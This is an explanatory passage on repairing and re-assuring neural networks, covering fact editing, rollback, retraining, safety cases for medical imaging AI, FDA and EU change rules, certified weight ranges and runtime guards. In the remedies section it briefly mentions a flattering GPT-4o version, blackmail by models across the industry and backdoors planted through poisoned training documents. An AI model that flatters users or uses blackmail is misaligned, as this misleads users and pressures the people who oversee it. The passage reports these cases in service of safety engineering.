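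$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The filter also removes part of the correction. For the key (1, 1), the original edit would change the output by (0.7, 0.7) and the filtered one by (0, 0.4), so the exact guarantee in ROME's formula no longer holds, and testing is needed to determine whether the new fact survives. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, MEMIT with REVIVE still had a success rate of 83% on one of the two benchmarks, where MEMIT alone had degraded rapidly. At that rate, about 1,700 of 10,000 corrections are ineffective. Zhang and colleagues went up to 20,000 edits, but their tests of general ability were mostly short language exercises, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

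Ren and colleagues doubt that any filter can solve the problem. They look at the layer's output, not its weights, and compare the size of an edit's effect with the size of the signal that is normally there. For a direction *k* in the output,

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where *cₖ* is the change that the edit causes in that direction, *n* is the number of sample inputs, and σₖ/√*n* is the typical strength of the signal. Some directions carry almost no signal. In one late layer of a Llama model, the strongest direction is 128 million times as strong as the weakest, so a change of the same absolute size is 128 million times as large in relative terms. Even a single edit often exceeds the normal signal in many directions, and the distortions build up as edits accumulate.

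Zhang and colleagues steer edits away from strong directions, while Ren and colleagues warn about weak ones. The two explanations may not conflict, because a large relative change in a direction that carries almost no signal may do no harm if later layers ignore it. Ren and colleagues say they do not assume these directions are meaningful. The disturbance experiment suggests that the weak channels of the weights, at least, can tolerate a lot of disturbance. The theory shows how an edit could spread damage, but it does not establish that this mechanism destroys the model.

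The experiments varied the number and complexity of the edits and tested mathematical reasoning as well as recall. Editing the weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities, and a simple retrieval system beat all the weight-editing methods in every condition. Retrieval keeps the corrected facts in a separate store, finds the relevant one when a user asks a question, and gives it to the model along with the question. The wrong fact stays in the weights, so retrieval is a workaround rather than a repair. It makes each query slower, and it fails if the search returns the wrong entry. But deleting an entry completely undoes the correction, and adding even thousands of entries doesn't damage the model's arithmetic.

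### Matching the remedy to the defect

| | What the engineer must know | How far the correction spreads | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | That an earlier version lacks the defect | To everything the update made worse | The update's improvements disappear and older defects return |
| Retraining | Which behaviour is wanted, and ideally why the model departs from it | From cases like the examples to quite different situations, depending on the data | Potentially any behaviour |
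| Editing a fact | The exact fact and its replacement | Usually to the edited question, less reliably to rewordings and consequences | Little that standard tests detect at first, then nearly everything after a thousand or more edits |

Because of these differences, some repairs cannot fix some faults. Engineers could not have used ROME to fix the flattering version of GPT-4o, because flattery affects answers about poems, medicines and business plans, and so has no single subject whose key they could look up. Rollback would not have stopped the blackmail, which appeared in models across the industry. Rollback removes a backdoor planted by poisoned documents only if the operator still has a version from before the model was trained on them.

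The remedies also need different evidence afterwards. After a rollback, the operator already has a record of how the restored version behaves with real users, which still applies if the surrounding software and the way people use it have not changed much. After editing a fact, the developer can check rewordings, consequences and neighbouring facts, but each new edit also means rechecking the earlier ones, because it can undo them. Retraining is the hardest to check because the correction is supposed to reach situations that nobody has listed. Anthropic's experience suggests keeping some tests, and any data modelled on them, out of the training process entirely. Even if a developer never trains on those tests, using them to choose between many candidate repairs will gradually make them less reliable, and the developer will then need new ones.

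## Keeping a safety argument valid after a repair

An operator who has repaired a network has to decide which of the old test results still apply. Repeating all the tests can cost more than the repair did, but if the operator repeats none, all the evidence comes from the network as it was before the repair. A safety case makes the decision easier because it records what each test was supposed to show.

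*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the network finds at least 90% of cancers". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

### A safety case for a network that reads X-rays

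Imagine a network that marks chest X-rays that may show lung cancer. A radiologist reads every X-ray and sees the network's mark next to it. The hospital's top claim is that its radiologists miss no more cancers with the network than they did without it. Four claims support this one:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network marks at least 90% of X-rays that show cancer | It marked 930 of 1,000 in a test |
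| It does so on both types of X-ray machine in the hospital, and on images rotated by up to 15 degrees | The same test, broken down by machine and repeated on rotated copies |
| Each mark reaches the right patient's record | Trial transfers between the hospital's computers |
| Radiologists catch enough of the cancers that the network misses | A trial in which 12 radiologists read 400 X-rays with and without the network |

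The case also depends on the assumptions that the hospital uses only machine types A and B, that its patients resemble those in the test, and that a radiologist reads every image.

The argument has to explain why all this is enough. Allowing for chance, 930 out of 1,000 means that the true rate is very probably above 91%, so the first claim is sound. But a network that finds 91% of cancers could still do harm if radiologists stopped looking carefully at unmarked X-rays. The top claim therefore depends heavily on the last row, which is also the most expensive to test. (A full case would set a limit on false alarms too.)

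### Building the argument for the learned part

Safety cases are much older than deep learning, and they usually describe parts that engineers designed to a specification. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) fills in the argument for a part that learned its behaviour. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages. For the X-ray network they would go roughly as follows:

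1. Scoping. Work out how the network could contribute to harm in this hospital, and how much the radiologist's check reduces the risk.
2. Requirements. Turn "don't miss cancers" into figures that a test can measure, including how the network must cope with variation, such as rotated images.
3. Data. State what the X-rays must cover, collect them, and explain any gaps.
4. Learning. Train candidate networks, choose one, and keep a log of the reasons.
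5. Verification. Have people who did not develop the network test it on data that the developers have never seen, or prove properties of it.
6. Deployment. Connect the network to the hospital's systems, test the whole, and monitor whether the assumptions still hold.

Each stage ends with a written argument, for which AMLAS supplies a pattern. A team that completes the process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency braking system.

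Gaps in the data are unavoidable. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The team has to explain why the missing ones don't matter. Some gaps do matter. For example, a well-known network for predicting kidney injury was trained on records that were 93.6% male. Labels can also be wrong. In one study of retinal images, the same network's error rate fell by 30% when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of majority vote, so a good part of its apparent error had come from the labels.

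If the evidence is a proof about small pixel changes, Hawkins and colleagues want someone to show how it relates to real conditions, such as rain.

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as given and mainly covers networks that learn once from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn by trial and error. Following the six stages produces an argument that a sceptical reader can check, but the argument may turn out to be weak, and following them doesn't make a network safe.

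### A real case, and how it changed without a repair

In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) built a safety case for software that three groups of NHS hospitals were trying out. The software, from the company Paige, examines scanned slides of prostate tissue. It reports whether a slide looks cancerous, marks the most suspicious spot, shades the suspicious areas on a map and grades the cancer. The pathologist makes the diagnosis and sees these results only after clicking a button.

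The team identified eight hazards, among them a missed cancer, a false alarm, a correct verdict that points to the wrong spot, and a late result. They estimated how likely each one was and how badly it could affect a patient. They rated a missed cancer as unlikely but very serious, which made it a moderate risk. They rated a late result as minor because the pathologist can work without the software.

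Software that points to the wrong spot can mislead a pathologist even when its verdict is right. In an earlier study, a pathologist correctly called a slide cancerous, then changed the diagnosis to benign after seeing the software's output. The software had also called the slide cancerous, but it had pointed to healthy tissue. Paige later added the shaded map, which shows all the suspicious areas, and the team lowered its estimate of the risk.

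Another change, one hospital's requirement to remove patients' identities before slides went to the software, created a new way for a result to end up with the wrong patient. The hospital's IT staff responded by generating a separate link for each patient. Neither change repaired the network's weights, yet both altered the safety case. The three hospital groups also connected the software to their computers differently, so one safety case could not simply serve all three.

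The published case is more a framework than a finished argument. Its ratings are qualitative, and it leaves the detailed evidence for its lowest-level claims to the hospitals' own safety teams. It also doesn't measure how well pathologists catch the software's mistakes. Two of its seven authors have worked for Paige. More evidence came from the main study in July 2026. Clare Verrill, who led that study and also worked on the safety case, says in the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) that the NHS can safely roll out the technology alongside expert pathologists.

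### Which evidence survives a repair

Suppose the hospital notices that its X-ray network often misses tumours partly hidden by the collarbone. The developer fine-tunes the network on 2,000 more X-rays of such tumours. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose sorting the claims after a change into valid, invalid and uncertain, then renewing the evidence for the last two groups in order of cost and importance. The same sorting works for the hospital's evidence:

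| Evidence | Status after the repair | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of how a missed cancer harms patients | Valid | Add the collarbone problem to it |
| Labels on the 1,000 test X-rays | Valid | Keep them, since the patients' diagnoses have not changed |
| Test results, overall and by machine type | Invalid | Rerun the test |
| Performance on tumours behind the collarbone | Missing | Collect fresh X-rays |
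| Transfers to patients' records | Uncertain | Keep the results if the file formats and software are the same, after a quick check |
| Trial with radiologists | Uncertain | Compare the old and new marks |
| Record of the network in daily use | Valid only for the old version | Start a new record |

Rerunning the main test takes a computer a few minutes, because the hospital still has the X-rays and their labels. Suppose the repaired network marks 938 of the 1,000 cancers. It finds 27 that the old one missed but misses 19 that the old one found. A radiologist should look at those 19. The repair is probably worthwhile if they are faint shadows that most people would miss, but something has gone wrong if they are large, obvious tumours.

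The hospital cannot test the repair on the X-rays that revealed the defect, because the developer has presumably trained the network on them. It needs other X-rays with tumours behind the collarbone. If the repaired network found the tumours in all 60 of a new set, the 3/*n* rule from the school-bus case would give an upper bound of about 5% on its miss rate for such tumours.

The trial with radiologists is the evidence most worth saving. If the old and repaired networks produce exactly the same marks on 388 of the 400 trial X-rays, the radiologists would have seen the same screen, so those readings still count and only the other 12 X-rays need reading again. The marks must also match in position, as the pathologist's changed diagnosis shows. Radiologists also learn where a tool tends to fail, and those who have learned to check behind the collarbone themselves may need to know that the weak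 spot has moved. Jia and colleagues similarly argue that clinicians need to hear about new behaviour and new kinds of failure after an update.

Caution should be the default. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, states that nobody can presume evidence is still valid after a material change. But caution is expensive. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite earlier work which found that engineers mostly maintain safety cases by hand, at great cost and with frequent mistakes, and tend to overestimate how much a change affects. Their tool automatically rewrites parts of the argument when a verification result changes. So far they have demonstrated it only for the design of an inspection robot in a nuclear store, not for changes in service.

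All this assumes that the operator knows about the change. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice. The operator of such an application could insist on a fixed version, or run a stored set of test questions every day and investigate when the answers change.

Monitoring a repaired network gradually builds a new record to replace the old version's. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes ACR Assess-AI, a service that compares the predictions of imaging software with diagnoses taken from radiologists' reports across many hospitals. When disagreement rises, clinical staff review the cases. This takes little extra work because the reports already exist. However, a radiologist who has seen the network's mark may repeat its mistake in the report, and the service would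 then count the mistake as agreement.

### Agreeing on changes in advance: the American plan

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device may need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time it changes the product, which would be slow for a network that needs regular retraining. To avoid this delay, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing certain future changes. It can then make those changes without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

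A plan has three parts, which Vecchione summarises in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. For the X-ray network they might look like this:

| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain to improve detection of tumours behind the collarbone; add machine type C |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Where new X-rays come from and who labels them; which training method to use; the results the new version must achieve; how to release it and inform users |
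| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, such as more needless follow-up scans because of extra marks near the collarbone |

The protocol matters most, because it sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the result. Suppose it requires that the new version find at least 90% of cancers and miss no more than 1% of those the old version found. The repair described above finds 93.8%, but it misses 19 of the 930 the old version found, or 2%, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A protocol with only the first requirement would have allowed the release. The comparison of sixteen repair methods suggests that a limit on regressions is worth including, since a repair can break nearly as many decisions as it corrects.

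An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and other non-specialists capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes.

A plan saves an application, but the manufacturer still has to do all the testing. It also covers only what the manufacturer thought of. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission. Several kinds of repair are likely to fall outside a plan:

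- A repair for a defect that nobody foresaw. A manufacturer can plan to retrain on images from a new machine, but hardly to remove a backdoor whose trigger and effect it doesn't know.
- A repair by a method that the protocol doesn't describe, such as changing a few weights directly when the plan provides for retraining.
- A repair that fails the tests in the protocol.
- A change in what the device is for. In the United States, Paige's detection software has approval only as a second check, after the pathologist has reached a judgement. Showing its verdict earlier would be a different use, even with identical weights.

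If a repair falls outside the plan, the manufacturer has to apply the FDA's ordinary rules. Under these, whether the change needs a new application depends largely on how much it could affect safety or effectiveness. The most urgent repairs are often for unexpected problems, and a plan helps least with those.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts similar duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some uses in policing, credit and medicine. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain that level throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against attacks listed in the article, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum figures, so a provider still needs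 something like a safety case to explain why 93% accuracy is appropriate for one use and 99.9% for another.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the requirements before selling it, in a procedure called a conformity assessment. The provider must repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

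The result is close to the American plan, but the European text doesn't prescribe the same three parts. It also allows an unplanned repair without a new assessment if the repair affects neither compliance nor purpose. With a neural network, the provider must test the repaired version to find out whether compliance is affected, so it has to gather much of the evidence before it knows which procedure applies.

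These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 included medical devices among those products.

One transitional rule could discourage repairs. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company with an old, unassessed network may prefer to leave a defect unrepaired, because a thorough repair could bring the whole system under the Act.

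### Keeping the weights inside a certified region

Much of the re-checking would be unnecessary if an engineer could know in advance that an update was harmless. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a range for every weight such that the network keeps a stated level of performance whatever values the weights take within their ranges. Together the ranges form a box *T* around the current weights, and the requirement is

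$$\mathbb{E}\,[\phi(\theta', x, y)] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \text{ in } T.$$

Here θ′ is any set of weights in the box, and φ is 1 if the network's output for input *x* differs from the correct answer *y* and 0 otherwise. The left side is therefore the average error rate, and δ is the highest rate allowed.

For example, a very small X-ray network takes two measurements of an image, *a* and *b*, and calculates the score *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* − 1. A score above zero means "cancer". Both weights are currently 1, and the box lets each vary from 0.4 to 1.8.

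| X-ray | (*a*, *b*) | Current score | Range of scores in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.2 to 4.4 |
| Cancer | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.2 to 4.4 |
| Healthy | (0.2, 0.3) | −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.1 |

No score can change sign, so every network in the box gets all three X-rays right. The developer can now retrain by any method and on any data. If training produces weights of 2.3 and 0.9, the program moves the first back to 1.8, the edge of the box, and the guarantee holds without a new test.

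Suppose the network misses a cancer with measurements (0.1, 0.4). The highest score that any weights in the box can give it is −0.1, so no permitted update repairs the error. Weights of 0 and 3 would classify all four X-rays correctly, but the box excludes them because the full set of good weights is not box-shaped.

For a real network, the program propagates ranges through the layers, much as a verifier does, except that the weights vary and the inputs stay fixed. It enlarges the box as far as the error bound allows. The largest boxes were not the most useful, because the search tends to widen the ranges of weights that hardly matter and leave the important ones almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and use whichever works best for the update.

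The guarantee also has to allow for the limited number of test cases. To be 95% sure of 90% accuracy in general, the box has to guarantee a higher accuracy on the *N* cases in the sample, with a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 cases, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the box must guarantee 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000, it is 1.2 points. The cases should not have been used to train the network or choose the box.

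The main weakness is that, as in verification, the bounds are looser in larger networks. This affects the early layers most, because their ranges influence everything after them, and in practice they may end up frozen. The experiments reflect this limitation. One network that the researchers updated as a whole had only two convolutional layers and a final one, and on a standard 18-layer image network they updated only the last layer. For language, they trained and updated a single layer on top of large models that stayed fixed. These updates kept useful guarantees, but the method may not be able to repair a defect in an early layer.

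Knowing what kind of update is coming helps a great deal. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the next task averaged 20% with an ordinary box. Using a small sample of the future data to decide which weights to leave free raised the average to 73%, although results varied widely between runs. A manufacturer with a change control plan would often have such a sample.

The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, which can stay level while the network gets wrong some cases it used to get right, or does worse on one group. The hospital could rely on the guarantee instead of rerunning the main test, but it would still need to review individual regressions and break down the results by machine type.

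### A guard that stays the same

Another way to keep old evidence valid is to rest the most important claim on something the repair doesn't change. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a design called Simplex. A network controls the system in normal conditions, and if a monitor detects danger, it hands control to a simpler, verified controller. The design matters particularly for large models, which are too big and too loosely specified for current verifiers.

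If a network chooses the dose in an insulin pump, a few lines of ordinary code can replace any dose above 5 units an hour with 5, and any dose with 0 when the patient's blood sugar is low. An engineer can prove that these limits hold for every number the network could produce. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it remains valid after any repair to the network, or even after the whole network is replaced.

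The guard protects only against what its rule describes. Too little insulin is also dangerous, but a network that always output a dose of zero would never trigger the upper limit. The guard also relies on the blood-sugar sensor being accurate. For the X-ray network, simple code can reject images from an unapproved machine but can't detect a missed tumour. The braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* has a monitor for images unlike those in its training data. Such monitors are often trained on data too, and those that are need their own safety evidence.

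The guard also needs something safe to do when it takes over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Handing control to a person works only if the person is ready.

A repair can also change how often the guard intervenes. If the old network triggered it once in 1,000 decisions and the repaired one triggers it once in 50, the safety limit still holds, but the staff who handle the interventions have twenty times as much work. An operator should therefore keep the proof of the limit but measure the intervention rate again.

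### Building up evidence in stages

When old evidence doesn't carry over and laboratory tests are not enough, the operator has to gather new evidence in use, ideally while a person can still catch mistakes. A pilot in Utah does this for a new system, and the same arrangement would suit a repaired one. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

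| Patients | Physician's role | Does a mistake reach the patient? | Upper bound on the error rate if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription first | Only if the physician misses it | 3% after 100 |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Yes, until the review | 0.6% after 500 |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Yes, and perhaps nobody notices | Depends on the sample |

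The bounds in the last column come from the 3/*n* rule. Observing 500 cases without an error is compatible with a true error rate of 6 in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for a mild treatment, but 500 cases provide very little evidence about rare harm. If one prescription in 10,000 caused a serious injury, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in the first 500. The short list of treatments is an important part of the safety argument because it limits how bad a mistake can be while there is still little evidence.

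The bound is also weaker for smaller groups. If 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin, on which acne can look different, the upper bound on their error rate is 6% even when the record shows no errors. As with the school buses, the true rate would be higher if reviewers missed errors. Reviewers may be inclined to agree with the AI if they see its choice first, and on the day of the prescription they can't see a reaction that appears weeks later.

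How well the weekly sample works depends on its size. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 1%. The chance that a week's sample contains an error is about 18%, and the chance of seeing at least one error over ten weeks is 87%. This is adequate for noticing slow deterioration but poor for checking a repair. After a significant change to the model, the operator would do better to go back to approving every prescription for a while and run the first 500 cases through the new version to see where its decisions differ.
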